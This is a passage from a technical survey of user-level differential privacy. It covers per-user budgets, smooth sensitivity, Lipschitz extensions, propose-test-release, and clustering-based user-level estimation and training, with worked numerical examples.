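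The usual approach divides each patient's privacy budget by the cap on records per patient. If the cap is 92, every X-ray gets a budget of about 0.087, even when it is the patient's only one. Most patients then have far stronger protection than the guarantee requires, which makes the model less accurate.

Kaiser and colleagues tried two ways of enforcing the smaller budgets in DP-SGD. One samples a record less often if its patient has many records, and samples other patients' records more often to keep the average batch size the same. The other samples all records at the same rate but clips each record's gradient to a maximum length inversely proportional to the patient's number of records.

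They tested both methods on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with 1 to 92 images each. The models had to detect five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. Accuracy was measured as the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it. At ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, averaged over five runs, both methods came close to the accuracy of record-level DP. Dividing everyone's budget by the cap became less accurate as the cap rose, but the individual budgets performed about equally well at every cap from 1 to 64.

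This result is encouraging because the record-level model protects patients much less. By group privacy, its guarantee for a patient with ten X-rays is only ε = 80. But the flat curve also means the extra X-rays hardly improved the model. With individual budgets, keeping up to 64 images per patient did about as well as keeping one. Kaiser and colleagues expect larger gains in datasets where users differ more.

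Individual budgets also change how much each patient influences the model. If every gradient reaches its clipping limit, a patient with 50 X-rays has the same total influence as a patient with one. This weights patients equally, as a cap of one record does, and carries the same risk of bias. Patients with many X-rays are probably sicker than average, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for them separately.

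Very heavy contributors remain a problem. At ε = 8, the Enron sender with 5,049 emails would have a budget of about 0.0016 per email. Kaiser and colleagues say that a cap may still help if some users have, for example, ten times as many records as others. They also treat record counts as public. They rejected a version that hides the counts by dropping a user's records once the budget runs out, because models often forget what they learned from dropped data.

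Another weakness of the sampling version is that a person's actual risk depends on other people's budgets, even though the formal guarantee still holds (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026, *Your Privacy Depends on Others*). In the clipping version, each person's protection doesn't depend on anyone else's budget.

### Budgets for both records and users

Sometimes records need different levels of protection. A bank might want to protect a large cash deposit more strongly than a coffee purchase, and some customers more strongly than others. *Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) presents a method that keeps within a separate privacy budget for every record and every user. The method still deletes records, but the budgets determine how many.

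The first step is prefix-truncation, which sorts each user's records from the smallest budget to the largest and keeps them in that order until the next one would take the total above the user's own budget. If each record has a budget of 0.1 and the user has a budget of 1, this is an ordinary cap of ten records.

The order of the records matters for privacy. Suppose a user with a budget of 1 has 100 records with budgets of 0.01 each, which all fit. A new record with a budget of 1 would displace all 100 if it came first. Sorting from smallest to largest budget puts it last, so the other records stay. With this order, adding or removing one record changes the truncated dataset by at most two records.

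Even two records can exceed a user's limit. Suppose the user's only record has a budget of 1, and a second record arrives with a budget of 0.01. The new record is considered first, and the old one is removed because their budgets total 1.01. In the later analysis, the privacy loss from adding the new record could then be as high as 1.01, although that record's own budget is only 0.01.

Ding and colleagues fix this with a procedure they call doubly-truncation, which gives all the remaining records the same budget, t:

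1. Delete every record with a budget below t.
2. Lower the budgets of the other records to t.
3. Keep as many of each user's records as fit within the user's budget.

Each user keeps at most their budget divided by t, rounded down, in records. At t = 0.2, for example, a user with a budget of 1 keeps up to five. A lower t retains more records but requires more noise. The method chooses t privately by trying a series of values, each double the last, and scoring each by the number of records it retains minus a penalty for noise. This choice uses half of each user's budget. The final analysis runs at t/4 to account for the budget already used and for the possibility that adding one record changes two.

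The experiments covered counts, sums and maximums on nine datasets, including bank transactions, salaries and online sales. The method had the lowest error in 26 of the 27 combinations of query and dataset. The exception was a count of Czech bank records, where its error was 16.4 per cent and the best alternative's was 5.6 per cent. Compared with the best alternative in each case, the method reduced the error by a factor of 16.56 on average, with a median of 6.61.

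The alternatives were mostly simple adaptations, because Ding and colleagues know of no earlier method that enforces both sets of budgets. Several had to allow for up to 65,536 records per user, which made them very noisy. The choice of t matters. In one case, doubling t from its best value increased the error more than 500-fold. The paper did not test model training.

### How much personal budgets can gain

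*Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) questions whether personal budgets are worthwhile. It studies people who supply one record each but want different levels of protection. The best known method for estimating an average gives person i a weight proportional to min(ε_i, t), which has the same form as the weights for unequal record counts. The paper compares this method with a much simpler one that discards everyone whose budget is below a threshold and uses that threshold as the budget for everyone else.

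| Privacy requirements | Most that discarding can multiply the mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Public data and one private level | 2 |
| Two private levels | 4 |
| m private levels among n people | the smaller of m² and (1 + log₂ n)² |

Reducing mean squared error by a factor of 4 is like having four times as much data. The actual gain is often much smaller. With 12 public records and 10,000 private ones at ε = 0.001, the ratio of mean squared errors is about 1.95, and it falls quickly towards 1 as the proportions change.

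Large gains from weighting require many privacy levels in the right proportions. Suppose one person accepts ε = 1, two people accept 1/2, four accept 1/4, and so on for ten levels and 1,023 people. Lowering the threshold by one level roughly doubles the number of people included but halves ε, so no threshold reduces the noise by much. Weighting uses all ten levels at once, and its mean squared error is at least 20 times lower than with any threshold.

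These results are about averages, so they don't show how much individual budgets improve a trained model. They also don't show that truncation is nearly as good when the budgets come from record counts. In that case, the heaviest contributors have the smallest budget per record, and the simple method would discard all of their data, while truncation keeps up to τ records from each.

Personal budgets also bring no benefit if the algorithm has to hide them along with the data. Cyffers and Ziani give a short proof of this known result. Any record can be exchanged for any other in two steps, going through a record with the strictest budget, ε*. Each step involves the strictest budget, so it can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^(ε*), apart from δ. The algorithm therefore has to give everyone a guarantee of 2ε*, even if most people asked for much less protection. Ding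 and colleagues avoid this by publicly assigning a budget to every possible record and hiding only which records are in the dataset.

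## Smooth sensitivity and noise fitted to the dataset

The methods so far mostly set the noise according to the largest change one user could make to the result in any possible dataset. In the actual dataset, one user may make far less difference. Smooth sensitivity adds less noise in such cases without breaking the privacy guarantee. It works well for statistics such as the median, but it doesn't replace a cap on records per user for totals and averages.

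### How the amount of noise can leak

The local sensitivity of a function f at a dataset D, written LS(D), is the largest value of |f(D) − f(D′)| over all neighbours D′ of D. The ordinary sensitivity, or global sensitivity, is the largest value of LS(D) over all datasets D.

In *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (2011, the full version of a 2007 paper), Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith use the median to show that adding noise in proportion to local sensitivity is not private. They assume that the number of people is public and that neighbouring datasets differ in one person's value.

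Suppose an analyst calculates what percentage of each sender's emails mention a lawsuit, and publishes the median for five senders. Consider two neighbouring datasets:

- With values of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, the median is 0, and no single change can move it. The local sensitivity is 0, so the analyst adds no noise and publishes exactly 0.
- With values of 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, the median is also 0, but changing one more value to 100 would move it to 100. The local sensitivity is 100, so the analyst adds a lot of noise.

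The datasets have the same median, but anyone who sees a figure other than 0 can rule out the first one, so the amount of noise reveals one sender's value.

### Smoothing the noise level

The smooth sensitivity of f at D also takes account of the local sensitivity at other datasets, with less weight on those farther away:

S(D) = max over D′ of LS(D′) · e^(−β·d(D, D′)).

Here d(D, D′) is the number of users whose data must change to turn D into D′, and β sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The maximum includes D itself, so S(D) is never below LS(D). Changing one user's data changes every distance by at most 1, so it changes S by a factor of at most e^β. In the example, the first dataset is at distance 1 from the second, so its smooth sensitivity is at least 100e^(−β), although its local sensitivity is 0.

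For a function that returns a single number, Nissim and colleagues give these rules for the noise:

- For δ = 0, set β = ε/6 and add Cauchy noise of scale 6S(D)/ε. The Cauchy distribution has a density proportional to 1/(1 + z²) before scaling.
- For δ above 0, set β = ε/(2 ln(2/δ)) and add Laplace noise of scale 2S(D)/ε.

Two neighbouring datasets can give output distributions with different centres and different widths. Half of ε covers the difference in centre and half the difference in width. Laplace noise needs δ because its tails fall so quickly that a small change in width can change the probability of extreme values by an arbitrarily large factor. Cauchy tails fall slowly enough to avoid this, but they make the average error infinite, so the median error, which equals the scale, is a better measure of typical error. Hladík and Tětek propose a newer noise distribution for smooth sensitivity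 that has Laplace noise as a limiting case.

Both rules use a larger multiple of the sensitivity than the ordinary Laplace mechanism, whose noise scale is the global sensitivity divided by ε. Smoothing therefore helps only if S(D) is well below the global sensitivity.

### The median, step by step

Suppose nine senders have values of 10, 14, 17, 19, 20, 22, 25, 30 and 40, and any value from 0 to 100 is possible. The median is 20. With ε = 3, the Cauchy rule gives β = 0.5.

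The calculation finds the largest local sensitivity that could result from changing k people's values. With no changes, one person can move the median by at most 2, from 20 to 22. Changing the 22 and the 25 to 100 leaves 30 as the next value above the median, so one further change could move the median by 10. Changing all four values above 20 to 100 leaves no values between 20 and 100, so one further change could move the median by 80.

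| People changed first (k) | Largest local sensitivity | Weight e^(−0.5k) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.14 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 81 | 0.08 | 6.6 |

The products keep falling after k = 5, so the smooth sensitivity is 10.8. The noise has a scale of 6 × 10.8/3, or about 22, so half of all published medians would be off by more than about 22. Laplace noise based on the global sensitivity of 100 has a median error of about 23, so using smooth sensitivity barely reduces the error with nine people.

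The gain is large in bigger datasets. If 1,001 people have values spaced evenly from 0 to 100, the smooth sensitivity is about 0.12 and the median error falls to 0.24, while the Laplace error stays at 23. Leaving no values between the median and 100 would now take 500 changes, and the weight at that distance is e^(−250). The analyst could therefore allow a much wider range of values without adding noticeable noise.

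Nissim and colleagues calculate the smooth sensitivity of the median in time proportional to n log n for n people. They also construct a function whose smooth sensitivity is hard even to approximate, so no fast method works for every function.

### Why totals and averages still need a cap

Smooth sensitivity helps with the median because many people's data would have to change to reach the datasets where the median is most sensitive. It doesn't help with the total number of emails unless each sender's contribution is capped. Without a cap, one new sender could add any number of emails, so the local sensitivity is infinite at every dataset, and so is the smooth sensitivity.

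After truncation at τ records per user, a new user can add τ records to any dataset, so the local, smooth and global sensitivities of the count are all τ. The cap makes them finite, but using smooth sensitivity instead of global sensitivity still doesn't reduce the noise.

Smoothing doesn't help much with an average of values between 0 and 1 either, even though the average can't change by more than 1. In the example archive of 19,900 emails, 50.2 per cent are about trading. One new sender with a million emails about other things would lower that to about 1 per cent. In any archive, a new sender with enough emails can move the average almost to 0 or almost to 1, so the local sensitivity is at least 0.5.

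*Differentially Private Data Analysis of Social Networks via Restricted Sensitivity* (Blocki, Blum and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem in a social network. An analyst wants to count the people who are friends with a spy. In a network where nobody has any friends, one spy could befriend everyone and raise the count from 0 to n − 1. Any smooth bound must therefore be at least n − 1 for this network.

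Epasto and colleagues' weighting method, "smoothly bounding" contributions, scales its noise to the most that any user could change the weighted result. It does not use smooth sensitivity, despite the similar name.

### When truncation affects other people

In a social network, each connection belongs to two people, so one person's connections can affect whether others exceed a limit on connections. *Analyzing Graphs with Node Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan, Nissim and colleagues, 2013) addresses this by combining truncation with smooth sensitivity. Its guarantee protects a person and all of that person's connections.

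The simplest method deletes everyone with more than D connections. Suppose D = 10 in a network of 100 people. Two people have 9 connections, three have 10, one has 11, and the other 94 have one or two each. If someone who isn't connected to the three people with 10 connections befriends them all, the method deletes all three for exceeding the limit. If the same person also drops a connection to the person with 11, the method no longer deletes the person who had 11. The truncated network can then differ in five people, counting the one who made the changes.

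In general, the local sensitivity of this truncation is 1 plus the number of people with D or D + 1 connections. To compute the smooth bound, for each k, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues count the people with between D − k and D + k + 1 connections, add 1 + k, and multiply by e^(−βk). The bound is the largest result. With β = 0.5, the example gives the following.

| k | Range of connections | People in range | 1 + k + people | After weighting |
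|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 11 | 4 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 9 to 12 | 6 | 8 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 8 to 13 | 6 | 9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 to 14 | 6 | 10 | 2.2 |

Larger values of k give at most about 2, so the smooth bound is 5. To publish a statistic, the analyst multiplies this bound by the statistic's sensitivity among networks where nobody has more than D connections. For the total number of connections, that sensitivity is D = 10, so the product is 50.

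Raising D to 15 lowers the smooth bound to 1.2, because nobody is near the new limit. The product falls to about 18, and the method no longer deletes anyone. In this case, a higher limit reduces both the bias and the noise, whereas raising an ordinary cap on records never reduces the noise in a count. Raising D further increases the product, to about 36 at D = 30, because the smooth bound can't fall below 1.2 at this β.

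The network is too small for the method to help. At ε = 3, Cauchy noise scaled to the smooth bound of 18 has a median error of about 36, while Laplace noise scaled to the global sensitivity of 99 has a median error of 23. But global sensitivity grows with the number of people, while the smooth bound depends mainly on how many of them are near the limit. If ℓ of the n people in a network are within ln(n)/β connections of the limit, the bound is at most ℓ + 1/β + 1. For a million people and β = 0.5, that range is about 28 connections on either side of the limit.

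An analyst who can't find a limit with few people near it can choose one at random, roughly between D and 2D. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show that this reduces the noise by a factor of about D, because a random limit is unlikely to fall where many people cluster.

They use a random limit to publish how many people have each number of connections. They prove that the error approaches zero in large networks where people have few connections on average, if the share of people with more than t times the average falls faster than 1/t². Many networks with a few very well-connected people don't meet this condition, because the share typically falls at a rate between 1/t and 1/t².

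Kasiviswanathan and colleagues also describe a way to run any algorithm that is private on networks where each person's connections are limited. The analyst privately estimates an upper bound L on the truncation's local sensitivity, then runs the algorithm on the truncated network with a budget of ε/L. The whole procedure, including the estimate, uses 2ε. If L is 5, the algorithm gets a fifth of the budget it would get if truncation affected only one person.

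This truncation deletes well-connected people altogether, so the people they knew also lose connections. Neither version restores the deleted people or connections. The smooth bound only determines how much noise the truncated network needs.

### Assuming that the data is well behaved

Blocki and colleagues assume something about the data, such as that nobody on Facebook has more than 5,000 friends. The restricted sensitivity of f is the largest value of |f(D₁) − f(D₂)|/d(D₁, D₂) over all pairs of datasets that satisfy the assumption. With the 5,000-friend limit, the count of people who are friends with a spy has a restricted sensitivity of at most 2 × 5,000 + 1 = 10,001. Its smooth sensitivity could be as large as the number of users, about 900 million in 2012.

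Adding noise scaled to the restricted sensitivity isn't enough to guarantee privacy, because the assumption might be false. Blocki and colleagues therefore replace f with a new function that equals f whenever the assumption is true and has this lower sensitivity on every dataset. The privacy guarantee then holds either way, but the answer may be wrong if the assumption is false. The analyst can't publish whether the answer was affected, because that could reveal private information.

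Such a function always exists if f returns a single number, but the general construction has to assign a value to every possible dataset, which is impractical. For networks, Blocki and colleagues offer a more efficient method that solves a linear program and deletes connections according to the solution. The program has a variable for every person and every pair of people, or about 500,000 for 1,000 people and 400 quadrillion for Facebook in 2012. Deleting everyone with more connections than a limit takes time proportional to the number of people and connections but, unlike Blocki and colleagues' method, can remove far more of the network than necessary.

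### Lipschitz extensions

Mathematicians call the replacement function a Lipschitz extension. A function is c-Lipschitz if changing one person's data changes its value by at most c, and an extension keeps this property on datasets outside the original set. Raskhodnikova and Smith (2015), in *Efficient Lipschitz Extensions for High-Dimensional Graph Statistics and Node Private Degree Distributions*, give the classic formula for a single number:

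g(D) = min over well-behaved D′ of f(D′) + c · d(D, D′).

For a count of records, this formula gives ordinary truncation. In the earlier dataset, 99 people have two records each and one person has 802. If a dataset is well behaved when nobody has more than 10 records, then c = 10. The best choice of D′ removes the heavy contributor, which leaves 198 records at a distance of one person. The result is 198 + 10 = 208, the number of records that a cap of 10 retains. This is 792 below the true total, so the extension has the same bias as the cap.

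Evaluating an extension can take exponential time, but faster versions exist for particular statistics. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues count connections by solving a maximum-flow problem, which finds how much can pass through a network with limited capacities. They count triangles with a linear program like the one in DP-S4S. *Node-Differentially Private Estimation of the Number of Connected Components* (2023) gives a polynomial-time method for counting the separate groups in a network.

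Extensions are harder to construct for functions that return several numbers. Suppose three datasets are each one step from a fourth and two steps from one another, and f maps the three to the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. Between any two of them, f changes by 0.5 per step. An extension that never exceeds this rate would have to map the fourth dataset to a point within 0.5 of all three corners. No such point exists, since even the centre of the triangle is 0.58 from each corner.

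This is an obstacle for model training because a model can have millions of parameters. An analyst can extend each parameter separately, but Raskhodnikova and Smith note that the sensitivity, measured by Euclidean length, may then grow by a factor of √p for p parameters. For a million parameters, that factor is 1,000.

Some lists of numbers have much better extensions. Raskhodnikova and Smith study the list of how many connections each person has, in descending order. Their extension limits the total change from removing one person's connections to 3D, and it can be computed in polynomial time. Lowering every number above D to D doesn't give this limit. If one person knows the other 999 people in a network and nobody else knows each other, lowering with D = 10 gives a list of one 10 and 999 ones. Removing that person's connections changes every number to 0, a total change of 1,009, whereas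 the extension would change by at most 30. Raskhodnikova and Smith use the extension to publish the distribution of connections. In networks with low average degree, the error approaches zero if the share of people with more than t times the average falls slightly faster than 1/t. Many heavy-tailed networks that the earlier guarantee excludes meet this condition.

### Testing whether a small amount of noise is enough

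Propose-test-release, which Dwork and Lei introduced in 2009, checks privately whether the dataset is far from any that would need more noise. Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release*, describe it as follows:

1. Propose a bound on the local sensitivity.
2. Find the smallest number of changes to the dataset that would push the local sensitivity above the bound. Add Laplace noise to this number, called the safety margin.
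3. If the noisy margin is above a threshold, publish the answer with noise based on the proposed bound. Otherwise, refuse to answer or add much more noise.

The margin is safe to use because changing one person's data changes it by at most 1. The threshold makes a dataset with a margin of 0 very unlikely to pass.

For the median with a proposed bound of 2, the dataset of 1,001 people with evenly spaced values has a margin of 20. If the noise has a scale of 1 and a dataset with no margin is allowed to pass with probability 0.00001, the threshold is about 10.8, so this dataset almost always passes. For the nine senders, changing one value is enough to exceed the bound, so that dataset almost always fails. An uncapped total fails with any bound because its margin is always 0.

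The method requires a sensible proposal and a way to calculate the margin. For some functions, calculating the margin would require searching an enormous number of possible datasets.

### Uses in model training

Wang and colleagues say they were the first to use propose-test-release in machine learning, to train models on data with some corrupted records. At each training step, their algorithm tests whether it can leave out the longest gradients, which may come from those records. If a batch has 100 gradients and the algorithm drops the ten longest, the local sensitivity is the length of the 91st shortest, which may be far below the global limit. If the safety margin is large enough, the algorithm uses the trimmed sum with less noise; otherwise, it uses the full sum with more noise.

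The baseline always used the trimmed sum and added noise scaled to its global sensitivity. At ε = 3, the test raised accuracy on uncorrupted images of handwritten digits from 87.5 to 91.4 per cent. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, it raised accuracy from 57.9 to 58.9 per cent at ε = 7. These results don't show whether the method is better than ordinary DP-SGD, which the comparison left out.

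Trimming also reduced accuracy, much as truncation bias does. On the digits at ε = 3, the comparison method was 91.3 per cent accurate when 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong, but only 87.5 per cent accurate when all were right. Wang and colleagues explain that long gradients often come from valid records that the model still misclassifies. With less corrupted data to remove, trimming discards more of these useful records.

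Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply smooth sensitivity to the model's parameters in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*. For each parameter, they calculate a range that contains every value it could have reached if up to k training records had been different. They use these ranges to derive an upper bound on the smooth sensitivity and add noise to the parameters, either once at the end or at several points during training. They report that, for small ε, the method significantly outperforms DP-SGD with the same batch size and learning rate on handwritten digits and film reviews. They acknowledge that it applies to a narrower range of models.

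One difficulty is that β must shrink as the number of parameters, p, grows. For Cauchy noise, it can be at most ε/(6p). With 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, a dataset that differs from the actual one in 4,000 records still has about half the actual dataset's weight. Because the weight falls so slowly, the ranges have to stay narrow even when thousands of records change.

Other work adds the noise to each prediction and leaves the model unchanged, which protects people only if the organisation keeps the model secret. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tests this on an artificial dataset of 3,000 points in two classes. For predictions far from the boundary between the classes, the bound on smooth sensitivity was several orders of magnitude below the global sensitivity. *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity* (2025) cites earlier uses of smooth sensitivity in decision forests,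 which combine many simple classification rules, and in principal component analysis, which summarises data with fewer variables.

The training methods of Wang and colleagues and of Ghitu and Wicker protect single records, so protecting users with either one would still require a cap on records per user. Neither study truncates users' records or measures the resulting bias, so they provide no evidence that fitting noise to the dataset reduces truncation bias in practice. It could help indirectly if the lower noise allowed a higher cap. Some user-level methods use a related test of whether different users' gradients agree, but they first average each user's records.

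## Averaging each user's records before adding noise

If users resemble one another, their averages get closer together as each user supplies more records, and an algorithm can use this to add less noise. Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning with User-Level Privacy* that the error due to privacy then falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of records per user. The argument for a cap, that hiding someone with more records takes more noise, therefore doesn't necessarily hold for such users.

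### Finding the cluster

Suppose n users each supply m independent records drawn from the same distribution, with values between 0 and 1 and mean p. Levy and colleagues treat n and m as public, so neighbouring datasets differ only in one user's values. The simplest private estimate is the plain average plus noise. One user can move the average by at most 1/n, so the noise has scale 1/(nε) regardless of m.

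That much noise covers a user whose own average jumps from 0 to 1. Such a jump is very unlikely when m is large, because the average of m records has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√m. The algorithm can't rely on this for privacy, since the guarantee has to hold for any data. It therefore finds the cluster privately and forces every user's average into a narrow range around it:

1. Average each user's records.
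2. Choose a radius r large enough that every average probably lies within r of p. A radius of √(ln(2n/γ)/(2m)) fails with probability at most γ.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width 2r, and move a copy of each average to the midpoint of its bin. Score each midpoint by the number of users below it or above it, whichever is larger.
4. Choose a midpoint with the exponential mechanism, using half of ε and favouring low scores. The result is probably near the median user.
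5. Clip the original averages to within 2r of that midpoint.
6. Average the clipped values and add Laplace noise of scale 8r/(nε).

After clipping, one user can change the final average by at most 4r/n. Dividing this by the remaining ε/2 gives the noise scale in step 6. The privacy guarantee holds even if users are nothing like one another, but the estimate may then be wrong.

### A numerical case

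Suppose 1,000 senders have 10,000 emails each, and 30 per cent of everyone's emails are about trading. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.001, the radius is about 0.027, which gives 19 bins. Almost all the averages lie between 0.285 and 0.315, in the bin with midpoint 0.296. That midpoint scores 0. Every other midpoint has all 1,000 senders' averages on one side and is less likely to be chosen by a factor of e^250.

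The algorithm then clips the averages to between 0.242 and 0.350, which changes none of them, and adds noise of scale 0.0002. The plain average would need noise of scale 0.001. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of emails and gives the sampling error as a standard deviation.

| Emails per sender | Sampling error | Noise, plain average | Noise, clipped to the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
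| 100 | 0.00145 | 0.00100 | 0.00215 |
| 1,000 | 0.00046 | 0.00100 | 0.00068 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.00100 | 0.00022 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00100 | 0.00007 |

Clipping beats the plain average only when each sender has at least 465 emails, because splitting the privacy budget and leaving room around the cluster of sender averages together multiply the noise by 8. Above that number, discarding records is a mistake, since keeping only 1,000 of each sender's 10,000 emails would more than triple both the sampling error and the noise.

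### The error rate

Levy and colleagues extend the method to records that are lists of d numbers, with length at most B. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors in the second term, the mean squared error is

V/(mn) + dB²/(mn²ε²),

where V is the variance of one record. The first term is the ordinary statistical error, and the second is the cost of privacy. Collecting ten times as many records from each user divides both terms by 10. Recruiting ten times as many users divides the first by 10 and the second by 100, so new users are worth more than extra records from existing ones.

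When each record is a list of d numbers, the algorithm first applies a random rotation to all the averages. This spreads the differences between users evenly over the d coordinates, so the algorithm can clip each coordinate to a much narrower range. It then estimates each coordinate separately and reverses the rotation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantee requires at least about √d/ε users, which is 1,000 for a million coordinates at ε = 1.

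Levy and colleagues prove a conjecture by Amin and colleagues that, with a fixed number of users, the error can't reach zero however many records each user supplies. The proof extends the earlier argument about a single heavy user to all n users. A dataset where every record is 0 and one where every record is 1 differ in all n users' records, so with δ = 0 the algorithm must give the wrong answer on at least one of them with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(nε)).

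That is 27 per cent for ten users at ε = 0.1 and negligible for 1,000 users at ε = 1. If users are alike, the permanent loss from privacy that Amin and colleagues describe is real but soon becomes too small to matter.

### Testing whether gradients agree

Levy and colleagues train models by applying the same method to each user's average gradient at every step. The method has to locate the cluster again each time, so over T steps each search gets a privacy budget of only about ε/√T and needs about √T/ε users to work.

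Asi and Liu (2023), in *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, replace the search with a test related to propose-test-release. Each training step works as follows:

1. Average the gradients of each user's records.
2. For each user, count the users whose average gradients are within a distance r, including that user. The mean of these counts is the agreement score, which is n if everyone agrees.
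3. Compare a noisy version of the score with a noisy threshold of about 4n/5. If the score is too low, stop and return the starting model.
4. Otherwise, count the users within 2r of each user. Drop anyone with fewer than n/2 and keep anyone with at least 2n/3. Between these limits, keep users with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1.
5. Average the remaining gradients and add Gaussian noise proportional to r/n.

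The test uses the sparse vector technique, so it can run at every step without splitting the privacy budget across steps. The number of users required then grows only with the logarithm of T.

Step 4 drops some users because of other users' data, which ordinary truncation must never do. With a sharp cutoff, changing one person's data could remove many others. With the gradual rule, it changes every other user's probability of being kept by at most 6/n, so only a few users are likely to enter or leave the average. Since the test has shown that most gradients are close together, these changes move the average by only about r/n.

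For convex losses, Asi and Liu prove that the model's expected risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most about

GR(1/√(nm) + √d/(n√m ε)),

without logarithmic factors. Here G is the greatest possible length of a gradient, R is the greatest distance between two settings of the parameters, and d is the number of parameters. By their comparison, the privacy term of Levy and colleagues grows with d instead of √d, which makes it 1,000 times larger for a million parameters.

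The original algorithm is very slow. With n users and m records each, it can need about (mn)³ gradient computations, or 10¹⁵ for 1,000 users with 100 records each. *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Lowy, Liu and Asi, 2024) gives algorithms that reach the same optimal risk with far fewer computations. If the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually, they need about (mn)^(9/8), or roughly 420,000 in this example, ignoring constant factors. For other convex losses, they need about n^(11/8)m^(5/4), or roughly 4.2 million.

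### Rare, very large records

A fixed limit on gradient length is unrealistic for some tasks, such as regression on data with no maximum value. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*, assumes only that certain averages are limited. For estimating a mean, G₂ limits the root-mean-square distance of a record from the true mean, and G_k limits the equivalent measure for k-th powers, which gives extreme records more weight. The smallest error that any method can guarantee, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, is then

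G₂/√(nm) + G₂√d/(nε√m) + min{G₂(√d/(nmε))^(1/2), G_k(√d/(nmε))^(1−1/k)}.

The third term is the error added by protecting users who have rare, very large records. With 1,000 users, 100 records each, one number per record, ε = 1 and G₂ = G₄ = 1, the three terms are about 0.0032, 0.0001 and 0.0002. If the analyst knows only G₂, the third term rises to 0.0032, as large as the sampling error. Extra records still reduce every term. Lowy proves a similar rate for training with convex losses.

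The agreement test alone doesn't achieve this rate, because its filter can discard unusual user averages that contribute a lot to the mean. Lowy's estimator uses the filter on half the users to find a rough centre. It then clips the other half's averages to a region around that centre, with a radius chosen to balance bias against noise. The estimator needs only about 1/ε users, up to logarithmic factors. The paper contains no experiments and leaves users with different distributions to future work.

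### What happens when users differ

Differences between users can introduce a bias much larger than the reduction in noise. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 senders write about trading in 20 per cent of their emails and the other ten in 80 per cent, with 10,000 emails each. The average over senders is 0.206. The method of Levy and colleagues finds the cluster near 0.2 and clips each sender's average to between 0.135 and 0.242. The ten unusual senders count as 0.242 instead of 0.8, so the estimate is about 0.200. This bias is about 26 times the noise, and the plain average would have been more accurate.

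The data passes the agreement test because about 98 per cent of pairs of senders agree, but the filter then drops all ten unusual senders. They lose influence because their data is unusual. Capping records would make no difference because everyone has the same number of emails.

If differences are more widespread, the averages don't form a tight cluster. In the numerical case, clipping is better than the plain average only if r is below 1/8. If the senders' true proportions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ above about 0.023, then with the same margin for error, r stays above 1/8 however many emails each sender supplies.

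This failure matters little when estimating a single proportion. At σ = 0.1, the differences between 1,000 senders already cause a sampling error of about 0.0032, three times the noise of the plain average. The failure matters more in model training, where every parameter needs noise.

Levy and colleagues allow for small differences between users' distributions. If Δ is the largest total variation distance between any user's distribution and a common one, the guaranteed error rises by at most (mn + 2)Δ times the maximum loss. With 1,000 users and 10,000 records each, a Δ of one in ten million makes this guarantee useless. This is only an upper limit on the error, so the method may tolerate larger differences in practice.

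Rameshwar and Tandon's formula makes no assumption about how users' data arise. If every user has the same number of records, with values between 0 and 1, and there are at least 2/ε users, it gives a worst-case error of 1/(nε). This error doesn't depend on m, and in the numerical case it is 0.001, the same as the noise of the plain average. The 1/√m improvement therefore comes entirely from assuming that users are alike.

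### Agreement in real text

Chua and colleagues tested whether Asi and Liu's method would help fine-tune a language model on the Enron emails and on book summaries. They compared it with plain user sampling, which draws a batch of users at each step, averages each user's gradients, clips the averages to length C and adds noise proportional to C. Both methods average over each user's records, but plain user sampling doesn't look for a cluster.

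They calculated the noise for batches of about 1,000 to 16,000 users, with two, five or ten records per user. In most settings, the method of Asi and Liu added less noise only if r was below a tenth of C. The observed r was about equal to C. For comparison, two perpendicular gradients of length C are 1.4C apart.

If r were small enough to reduce the noise, the data would therefore almost certainly fail the test, and the algorithm would return an untrained model. Raising r enough for the data to pass would require more noise than plain user sampling does. Chua and colleagues conclude that assuming independent records from a common distribution is too restrictive for such data.

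More records per user would probably not solve this. If gradients followed the 1/√m rule, reducing the ratio from 1 to 0.1 would take 100 times as many records from each user, so a user with ten records would need 1,000. The median Enron sender has two records, and no book in the other dataset has more than 266. Differences between writers would also eventually stop the ratio from falling.

### Unequal record counts

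Most of this theory also assumes that everyone has the same number of records, m. Levy and colleagues say their results extend to unequal counts if the median count replaces m. The standard method discards everyone below the median and keeps the median number of records from everyone else, which reintroduces severe truncation. Keeping two emails from half of the Enron senders would leave about 18,000 of the 240,173 records.

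Cummings and colleagues show how much data the standard method can waste when users are alike. In their example, 9,900 users have one record each and another 100 have 10,000 each. The median number of records per user is 1, so the standard method uses one record from each of 5,000 users. At ε = 1, its mean squared error is on the order of 1/10,000. Their weighting method reduces the error to the order of 1/1,000,000.

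The method still limits the weight of heavy users. When record counts are private, it estimates one of the largest counts and treats any user with more records as having that many when it sets weights and clipping ranges. Those users' averages still include all their records. Keeping the counts private also requires a propose-test-release check and lowers the limit on the largest count from about nε times the median to about nε² times, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is a tenfold reduction at ε = 0.1.

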